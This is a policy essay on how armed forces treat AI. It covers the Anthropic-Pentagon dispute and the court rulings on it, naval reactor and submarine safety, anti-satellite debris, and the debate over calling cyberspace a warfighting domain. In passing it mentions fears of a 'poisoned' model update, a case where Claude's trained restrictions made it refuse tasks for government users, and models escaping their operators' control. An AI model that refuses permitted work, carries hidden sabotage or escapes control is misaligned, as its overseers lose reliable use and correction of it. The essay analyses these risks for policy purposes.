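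The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its new contract with the Pentagon. But it is department policy, so a defense secretary can change it without asking Congress. Hegseth did not mention it in the January memorandum, but he told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his instructions. The new board can also waive non-statutory requirements such as the reviews. Congress has required regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and these would help it notice if the reviews became a formality.

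### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to set its own limits on autonomous weapons by contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had received clearance for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These facts, which both sides agreed on, come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

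In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months arguing over those two by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the central AI office. During those months, Hegseth's January strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

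Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

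The Pentagon objected to a company deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Michael said that in December, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

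Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the Pentagon. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential.

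Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to defence. He made a formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

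### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures while she heard the case, and on 27 August she ruled most of them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

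Lin also examined Michael's security claim that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The company showed that it could do neither once the Pentagon had installed a model, and that it could not see what users typed. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested only on its distrust of the company. Lin thought the continuing contract talks, and the government's interest in Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

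The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other law, declined in April to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict". Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

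| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 provision on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

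In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary. The department would need future versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law did not require bad intentions.

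Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings do not formally conflict. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November.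 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a good argument for choosing another supplier. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight, and commanders need to know that their software will work. This justifies ending a contract, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why the Pentagon had to label the company a security risk.

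The government's best safety argument also supports Anthropic's position on weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If Claude is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to trust in its information systems, then Claude and its competitors are also too unpredictable to fire weapons without human supervision.

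The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may make testing less informative. A developer usually knows more than its customer about where a model fails. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was not ready for a particular use and lost the Pentagon's business, although the company's wider political views and public criticism also angered officials. Another supplier with the same doubts could still report them privately but would have good reason not to write them into a contract.

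### Reactors, submarines and aircraft carriers

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is strong evidence that armed forces can be careful under pressure. Its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation, and the Navy reports no reactor accident in that time. The Soviet navy, which was competing with the US Navy, had several reactor accidents. In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant in the North Atlantic, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation sickness within weeks.

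Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American naval reactor programme for over three decades. He worked for both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so neither could easily overrule him, and he personally interviewed officers for nuclear ships. His successors still answer to both the Navy and the Energy Department, and an admiral who wants a ship at sea sooner cannot order them to approve its reactor. Each successor serves for eight years, longer than in almost any other military appointment, and is responsible for reactors from design to disposal.

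The Navy was less careful with the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963, the USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which shorted electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. Ice then probably blocked the compressed air that should have brought the submarine to the surface. During Thresher's last refit, the shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard, but it did not test the thousands of others.

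The Navy responded within months with a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine recover from flooding. For each part, builders must keep physical evidence that it meets the standard, such as test results and records of materials. A programme manager controls money and schedule but may choose only among options that an independent technical authority has accepted, and a separate safety office audits both.

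Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes. Since then it has lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not received SUBSAFE certification. Better technology probably explains part of the drop. SUBSAFE can be cheated. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state admitted that she had spent several decades falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. No submarine sank as a result, perhaps because the Navy requires large safety margins.

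Aircraft carriers have also been a success, but their safety depends more on the crew's habits than on certificates. They launch and land aircraft on a crowded deck with a young crew that is always changing. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), a study of carriers by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, describes how crews train constantly, several people check each step, and authority passes in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

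The Navy took decades to develop this safety discipline. In 1954 alone, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft, before better carrier decks, standard procedures and stricter training brought the losses down. Critics of the research include Scott Sagan, who found in his work on nuclear near misses that secrecy and blame often stopped military organisations from learning. The Berkeley group mostly watched peacetime operations, when a captain worried about safety could suspend flights.

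The same Navy had fatal accidents after it let demand for ships override the checks. In 2017 two destroyers based in Japan, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, separately collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. GAO found that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June, up from 7 percent two years earlier. Commanders had kept sending the ships to sea because operations needed them, which comes close to treating certification as a blocker.

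### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Independent authority is the easiest condition to copy. A technical body could have its own budget, the power to keep a model out of a weapon or headquarters, and a leader whom the people in charge of deployment could not dismiss. The Pentagon has instead shrunk its test office, and the official who oversees its AI office also runs the board that can waive requirements. A later secretary could reverse these changes with a memorandum, but a law would last longer, as it has for naval reactors.

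Slow change is harder to arrange for AI than for naval reactors. A reactor design stays in service for decades, so engineers can learn from one ship and correct the next. The Pentagon wants to replace its AI models within 30 days of each new release. Evidence about an old model is only a limited guide to its replacement, which may have new abilities and faults. The Pentagon could update weapons and command systems more slowly while giving office staff the latest models at once, and the delay would be only a small disadvantage in most wars.

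The condition AI most clearly lacks is known physics. An engineer can calculate the water pressure on a submarine's hull and choose steel that will withstand several times as much. SUBSAFE's evidence depends heavily on this knowledge of how steel behaves under pressure. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for a language model, so testers have to try examples and hope that a real crisis will resemble them, even though an enemy will look for the cases they missed.

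Practice may be a partial substitute. Aircraft carrier crews became reliable through practice rather than calculation, because they repeat the same task thousands of times and see at once when it goes wrong. Some military AI offers similar feedback. If software orders the wrong spare part, a mechanic finds out within days. But a model that advises on whether an attack has begun may get only one real test, and officers may never learn whether its advice was good.

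The Navy also owned its reactor designs and understood them as well as its contractors did. The Pentagon buys frontier models from companies that keep many training details private. Until it can train its own models, it has to rely on those companies to report weaknesses. To meet the Navy's standard of care, it would have to welcome a supplier who says a product is not ready.

### Debris and traffic in orbit

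In space, armed forces have accepted some restraint while continuing to prepare for war. China's 2007 anti-satellite test left thousands of fragments in orbit. The United States still destroyed a failing satellite in 2008, and India destroyed a satellite in 2019, both at low altitudes where most of the debris soon fell to earth. On 15 November 2021 Russia broke up an old satellite into more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

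In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground, the sea or the air. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on other countries to do the same, while China and Russia voted against it. More than 30 governments have made their own pledges. The United States gave up little, because the 2008 operation had already shown that the weapon worked. The Pentagon could still keep such missiles, use them in war and develop jammers. But the pledge did limit debris that would have endangered American satellites as much as those of other countries.

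The armed forces also took on routine safety in orbit, because they had the best radars. After an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, the military began warning operators around the world about possible collisions. Most of this work had little to do with fighting, and it took up people commanders wanted for other tasks. In 2018 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to take over the civil warnings, while the Pentagon kept its own catalogue of objects in orbit.

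Commerce did not send its first warnings until September 2024, and they went to a small group of operators. The following year the administration proposed cancelling the system, arguing that private companies could do the job. Industry groups representing about 450 companies objected, and appropriations committees in both houses of Congress voted to keep it. The military was willing to give up a safety service, but the civilian office that took it over had no powerful department to defend its budget.

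Loss of control is the AI danger most like debris from anti-satellite tests, because a model that escaped its operators could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. That gives competing states a reason to agree on limits. But satellite operators can track most large fragments and usually tell which test produced them, whereas if a government pledged not to run a dangerous kind of AI experiment, its rivals would have to trust it about what happened inside a data centre.

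## Whether the label itself causes these changes

After armed forces began to treat cyberspace and space as domains, both gained funding, commanders and secrecy, and some of this is now happening to AI. That does not prove that the label caused these changes. There are three main explanations for the pattern.

One explanation is that the label changes how people think. An official who calls a network a domain starts to picture it as territory and ask who controls it. If this explanation is right, most of the changes should come after the label, and countries that use different words should build different institutions. A technology without the label should also fare worse than an equally useful one that has it.

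Armed services may also use the label to win resources, whether or not anyone believes AI is a domain. If so, organisations that expect to gain would probably campaign for the label and stretch its definition to cover what they already do. A technology without a powerful sponsor would probably not get the label.

The technology and its threats might have produced these changes without the label. If so, countries that depend on networks and suffer attacks through them would build similar forces at about the same time, whatever label they used.

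More than one of these can be true of the same case. The people who first promote a label may only want a bigger budget, while officers who join ten years later learn it as a fact about war.

### Libicki's argument against the word

In *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), RAND researcher Martin Libicki made the best-known case that the label misleads planners. He stressed that the owners of cyberspace, which is man-made, can also remake it. He called it "highly malleable by its owners, hence its defenders" (quoted in Denning, 2015, *Rethinking the Cyber Domain and Deterrence*). Unlike a general, who cannot move a mountain range, the owner of a network can change the terrain by disconnecting a machine or replacing a faulty program.

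An outsider can take over a computer only if somebody made a mistake in building or running it, because a computer should obey only its owner. Libicki (2014), in *Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist*, called these mistakes "artifacts of systems programming", which engineers can reduce and perhaps almost eliminate. Defence is therefore mostly engineering, while attackers mostly rely on reverse engineering, which means studying a system to find where it will fail.

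Calling cyberspace a domain draws attention away from this work. Planners borrow ideas from the older domains, such as "control, maneuver, and superiority", according to an extract in *misleading cyber metaphors* (2015), a blog post by giddyminds, a former teacher at the National War College. These ideas make sense at sea, where a navy that sinks the enemy's fleet can sail more freely. But disabling one group of foreign hackers does not repair a command's own network, and the next group can use the same flaws.

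Libicki thought the label also led planners to defend the wrong thing. They tried to protect the whole network when they should have asked whether a mission could continue if part of the network failed. Staffing was another problem. In most military organisations, enlisted troops outnumber officers by more than four to one, which works when commanders can break a job into routines and train people to follow them. Hacking depends much more on a few exceptionally skilled people, so he wanted the armed forces to work out which skills they needed before deciding on ranks.

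His later essay applies the same reasoning to software flaws. Spies, commanders supporting troops in battle, and planners trying to put pressure on a whole country may all want to use the same flaw, and a destructive attack usually reveals it. If ambitious officers come to believe that putting pressure on whole countries leads to the top jobs, they will move into that work, and flaws may be set aside for it. This worry is more specific than one about a general taste for secrecy, because it suggests that a command's career structure could affect which flaws the government keeps.

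Denning, a computer scientist, replied that the older domains are not so natural either. There was no air domain before aircraft, and soldiers fight on land full of roads, bridges and buildings. She also thought cyberspace was much harder to change than Libicki supposed. Engineers designed a new version of the internet's basic addressing system in the 1990s, but in May 2014 more than 96 percent of the traffic reaching Google's servers still used the old one. Power and water companies ran old control software with almost no security because they feared an update would interrupt service. The armed forces often took five to ten years to buy new technology.

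Denning was right about the pace of change. But a military commander can do little about most of the obstacles she listed, which were technical standards, old software, procurement rules and cautious operators. A regulator or a standards body could do more. Her evidence suggests that Libicki was too optimistic about defence, but it gives little reason to put a warfighting command in charge of it.

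AI only partly fits his argument. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off, which is more control than a navy has over the sea. But the developer cannot simply patch a flaw in the model's weights, and superiority over a rival would not help it fix the flaw.

### How the word entered doctrine

Libicki argued from how computers work. Jordan Branch's *What's in a Name?* (*International Organization*, 2020) instead used official documents to examine how the idea of cyberspace as a domain became entrenched in US doctrine and what effects it had.

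His main concept is the "foundational metaphor", an unstated comparison that comes with a label. A listener can disagree with an officer who says that the internet is like a battlefield, but "the cyberspace domain" builds the comparison into the name, and anyone who wants to discuss the subject has to use that name. Some arguments then become easier to make. For example, it sounds natural to say that a domain needs a commander, but odd to say that a collection of software does.

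Branch traced the terminology through US military strategy and doctrine and found that it helped the armed forces expand their role in cybersecurity, and that some groups inside the Pentagon used it to argue for Cyber Command. In a 2010 article, for example, William Lynn argued that the new domain required a new organisation.

This evidence supports both of the first two explanations, because officials with a stake in the outcome used the metaphor and it seems to have influenced others. It cannot show what would have happened without the metaphor. Documents record the arguments officials chose to make, and the 2008 breach of military networks gave them another good argument in 2010.

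There is plenty of evidence that military services wanted the label for their own purposes. According to Withers's *What is the Utility of the Fifth Domain?*, the political scientist Thomas Rid called the idea of cyberspace as a "fifth domain" a "US Air Force lobbying gimmick", though he accepted that its origin did not make it useless. Within a year of adding cyberspace to its mission, the Air Force set up its own provisional cyber command, according to Butler. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's chief of staff joked that cyberspace now included everything "from DC to daylight", meaning from direct current to visible light. An article in The Strategist suggested that people keep proposing a sixth domain because they expect funding to follow recognition.

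But in 2008 the Air Force gave up its plan for a major command for cyber and settled for a smaller organisation under its space command. The following year Robert Gates gave the main cyber mission to a joint headquarters. The competition for resources explains who promoted the label and why the early definition was so broad, but it is less good at explaining who ended up in charge.

### A security problem before it was a domain

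Officials had been describing computers as a danger to the nation for years before they settled on the word "domain". International relations scholars call this securitisation. In the theory, which the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s, a speaker securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, usually the state or the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can deal with the issue faster than usual and break rules it would normally have to follow.

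In 1998, the Copenhagen School decided that the Pentagon's attempt to securitise cyberspace had too little effect on other areas of security to matter. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, argued that this was no longer true. They described cyber security as "computer security" plus "securitization". Computer scientists had mostly discussed how to write programs with few serious bugs, until others connected those bugs to national security. An American scientific board warned in 1991 that a terrorist might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb.

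Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three habits of argument that were especially strong in this field:

- *Hypersecuritisation* describes a chain of disasters in which a damaged network brings down power, transport, banks and the armed forces almost at once.
- *Everyday security practices* connect such disasters to familiar troubles such as credit card fraud, and make each computer user partly responsible for national safety.
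- *Technification* presents a question as one that only experts can answer, which makes a political choice look neutral.

The last of these describes the classified AI test fairly well. The NSA director uses technical measurements to decide how much hacking ability is too much, but the decision is also a judgement about how much risk the public should bear and who may use a powerful tool. The Commerce Department's sudden order to Anthropic in June 2026 also resembles the exceptional measures in the theory, since officials used an export law to do something Congress had never clearly authorised.

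Much of what people attribute to the domain label may come from the older and broader habit of treating computers as a matter of national security. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite President Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure and President Bush's 2003 cyberspace strategy as signs that cyber security had been securitised. Both came before the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain in 2004.

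That habit also narrowed the subject. In the 1990s, some specialists used the term "cyberspace safety" for the danger that complicated systems would fail unpredictably without being attacked. In June 2007, 20,000 Danes went without their medicine because a server broke down at the agency that passed prescriptions to pharmacies. Failures like this got far less attention than the attacks on Estonian websites a few weeks earlier, which newspapers called the first war in cyberspace. The British and American AI institutes have since faced a similar choice between focusing on malfunction and focusing on misuse.

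Securitisation theory does not address whether a threat is real. Hansen and Nissenbaum deliberately removed the word "exaggerated" from an earlier definition of hypersecuritisation because it implied that someone could measure the true danger. When they wrote, no cyberattack had caused a disaster on the scale officials described. WannaCry and NotPetya later did billions of dollars of damage, so the warnings had some basis, although neither attack came close to causing a country to collapse. This literature therefore does little to rule out the third explanation, that the threats themselves drove policy.

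### What the label made possible

Defenders of the label mostly make a practical argument. Withers, a Royal Air Force officer, accepted that the term "cyberwar" was largely meaningless but still thought it sensible to call cyberspace a domain, because armed forces have to train and promote specialists and put someone in command of them. Aircraft created the same need a century ago, and airmen eventually got their own services because their work required a different way of thinking. He quoted the strategist Colin Gray, who expected organisations devoted to space and cyberspace to improve faster than units that treated them as a secondary concern.

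Withers also valued the word because it translates technical plans into terms commanders understand. Commanders who know nothing about network protocols can follow a plan that describes moving through a network to deliver a "payload" to a target. Libicki would reply that such language misleads them. Both could be right, since a comparison that helps an outsider understand a plan may still be a poor guide for the person who has to design it.

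The label can also make somebody accountable. Before Cyber Command existed, a member of Congress who wanted to know about military hacking had to ask several services and agencies. Now one commander testifies every year and defends a published budget.

This accountability mainly covers how the Pentagon spends money and runs its forces. Outsiders have lost influence over operations. In *Cyber as statecraft, not war*, Wilde (2022) notes that the first Trump administration withheld its 2018 directive on cyber operations from Congress, although the Biden administration later gave the State Department more ability to monitor such operations. He adds that the annual defence act had become almost the only way for civilian departments to get their own cyber measures through a deadlocked Congress. If that is right, even civilian cyber policy now depends partly on the committees that oversee the armed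 forces.

### The electromagnetic spectrum and AI

The electromagnetic spectrum offers a rough test of the label's effect, because the Pentagon considered making it a domain but decided against it. In December 2015, while the Pentagon was still considering the idea, a news report quoted in TaoSecurity's *Domain Creep Maybe Not* (2015) said the label could bring "new funding and clear focus" to a field with a long history of shortages and poor coordination.

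The electromagnetic spectrum did reasonably well without the domain label. The Pentagon kept buying jammers and radar defences, issued a joint manual, and published its Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority Strategy in October 2020. But institutional focus developed more slowly, and the spectrum still has no combatant command. In December 2020, GAO reported that the Pentagon had not fully carried out its 2013 and 2017 spectrum strategies, partly because it had not put senior leaders with enough authority in charge.

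This is hard to explain if technology alone decides which fields get commands. Libicki expected electronic warfare to keep having larger effects in battle than hacking, because any force that uses radio can be jammed, however good its software is. The war in Ukraine, where both sides have jammed drones and guided weapons on a huge scale, has mostly borne this out. On military usefulness alone, the spectrum should have had a command before cyberspace did. Libicki noted that it lacked "a strong proponent", which favours the explanation based on competition for resources. The lack of a domain label may have mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from the lack of a proponent, because a strong proponent would probably have won the label.

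AI has followed a similar path with far more money, but the Pentagon's central AI office still commands no forces. The two cases suggest that the label is tied more closely to who is in charge than to how much the Pentagon spends. Even that link is loose, because the Senate committee has proposed allowing a command for robotic systems.

### Other countries

Avoiding the word "domain" seems to have made little difference to Britain's cyber funding or its decision to build a cyber force. According to Withers, British doctrine in the early 2010s called land, sea, air, space and cyberspace "environments" because "domain" implied a dominion that forces would enjoy only briefly. Britain nevertheless announced £650 million of new money for cyber security in 2010, amid deep defence cuts, and set up a National Cyber Force in 2020, though by then British officers had adopted "domain".

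The label may have made some difference to the kind of cyber force Britain created, though British institutions are a more likely reason. The National Cyber Force is a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, with no separate combatant command like the American one. Israel, one of the most capable countries in cyber operations, announced a cyber command in 2015 but abandoned the plan in 2017. It left cyber attack with military intelligence and cyber defence with the branch that runs the army's communications.

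China used the language of domains but did not at first organise its forces to match. Its May 2015 defence white paper discussed outer space and cyberspace as separate "critical security domains". On 31 December of that year, it created the Strategic Support Force, which combined space, cyber and electronic warfare units under one headquarters. In April 2024 it dissolved this force and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. The new structure follows the domains more closely, but China's government has said little about why it made the change. Dissatisfaction with the old headquarters would explain it as well as the influence of the domain label would.

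Many other countries have built military cyber organisations. A chairman of the Joint Chiefs, cited in War on the Rocks, counted more than 20 foreign states with organisations for bringing cyber operations into conventional war plans. Jason Blessing's *The Global Spread of Cyber Forces, 2000–2018* (2021) introduced a global dataset of cyber forces, sorted by organisational model (a branch of an existing service, a separate service or a joint body) and by how high their command ranks.

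The spread of these forces is good evidence that shared technology and shared threats matter. Norway had a cyber defence force by 2012 and the Netherlands had a cyber command by 2014, both before NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain in 2016. But armed forces also copy one another, and the Pentagon had been promoting the idea of cyberspace as a domain since 2004. A country might build a cyber command because it faces hackers, or because the United States has one and its officers want a counterpart. The differences between countries suggest that other factors matter too, since technology and threat alone should not produce so many different structures. A dataset of this kind could separate the explanations better if it also recorded when each country first called cyberspace a domain.

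### What experiments show

Countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of a label. Experiments avoid this by giving similar people different descriptions of the same problem. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked nearly 500 people how to reduce crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting the city. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly proposed social reforms.

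The difference of nearly 20 percentage points from a change of metaphor has not held up well, so it isn't a strong reason to worry about the word "domain". Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four similar experiments, published in 2014, and found no effect of the metaphor. Members of the public who read one paragraph also differ from officials who have used a term for years, attend meetings about it and may owe their jobs to it. Long exposure could make the effect larger, or expertise could make it disappear.

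Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment closer to real policymaking in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy, varied the content of the messages, and recorded who followed the links. Legislators responded to stories about AI about as often as to expert information, even though the subject is technical.

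This suggests that a vivid account of a contest with a rival could compete with a technical briefing for a politician's attention. But the messages emphasised ethics or economics, so the experiment did not test a military frame. Following a link is also a much smaller decision than approving a budget or choosing a lead agency. A closer test would describe the same AI accident to some officials as a setback in a contest with China and to others as a safety failure, then ask both groups who should investigate it and whether the findings should be public.

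### Other ways to see the problem

The choice of frame matters most when it determines which institution takes charge. Several alternatives to the military frame already have institutions, laws and trained staff to support them.

| Frame | Existing model | What it would change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | World Health Organization, national disease agencies | Fast reporting of dangerous incidents across borders, and monitoring of effects on the population |
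| Aviation safety | Independent crash investigators, certification of aircraft | Approval for particular uses, protected reports from staff, and published investigations |
| Statecraft and intelligence | Diplomats, police, spies, civilian cyber agencies | Civilian leadership, with the armed forces in support |

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. A similar rule for AI would require a government to warn other countries, including rivals, about a model that had escaped its operators' control. Disease agencies also watch for unintended harm, so treating AI as a public health problem would leave room for the slow social effects that security agencies tend to neglect.

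Governments sometimes delay reporting outbreaks because they fear losing trade and tourists, and they might be even slower to admit that they had lost control of a model. The frame can also put too much responsibility on individuals, and the maker of the faulty software can easily escape attention. Hansen and Nissenbaum noticed that talk of "viruses" and "infected computers" presented careless users as a danger to everyone else, and that FBI officials had suggested licences for computer owners.

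The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines or promote flying, so it has little reason to protect anyone's reputation. Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. A similar arrangement for AI would let a company's engineers, or a military operator, describe a near miss without ending their careers. It would also have made an investigation like the one into the attack on Hugging Face compulsory. In that case, OpenAI invited outsiders in voluntarily.

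Aviation regulators can still become too close to the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI regulators would depend on the companies at least as much, because the companies understand their models better than any government does. Aircraft and naval reactor designs also change much more slowly than AI models.

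**Statecraft and intelligence.** Wilde, writing for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that most hostile activity online is spying, theft and subversion, and that states often choose it as an alternative to war. He cites the limited results of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine in 2022 as evidence that hacking rarely decides a conflict. He would shift money to police, diplomats and civilian defenders, and make the Pentagon an "adjunct, not a centerpiece". The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, argues that modern societies have proved more resilient than military planners often assume, and prefers decentralised repair and recovery to central command.

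Applied to AI, this approach would treat the theft of model weights as espionage and the criminal use of models as a police matter. CISA and the State Department would gain influence, the Pentagon would lose some, and nobody would expect a final victory. The approach would probably help less with alignment, because diplomats, detectives and spies are also trained to look for an opponent, and an intelligence agency has as much reason as a military command to keep a model's flaws secret.
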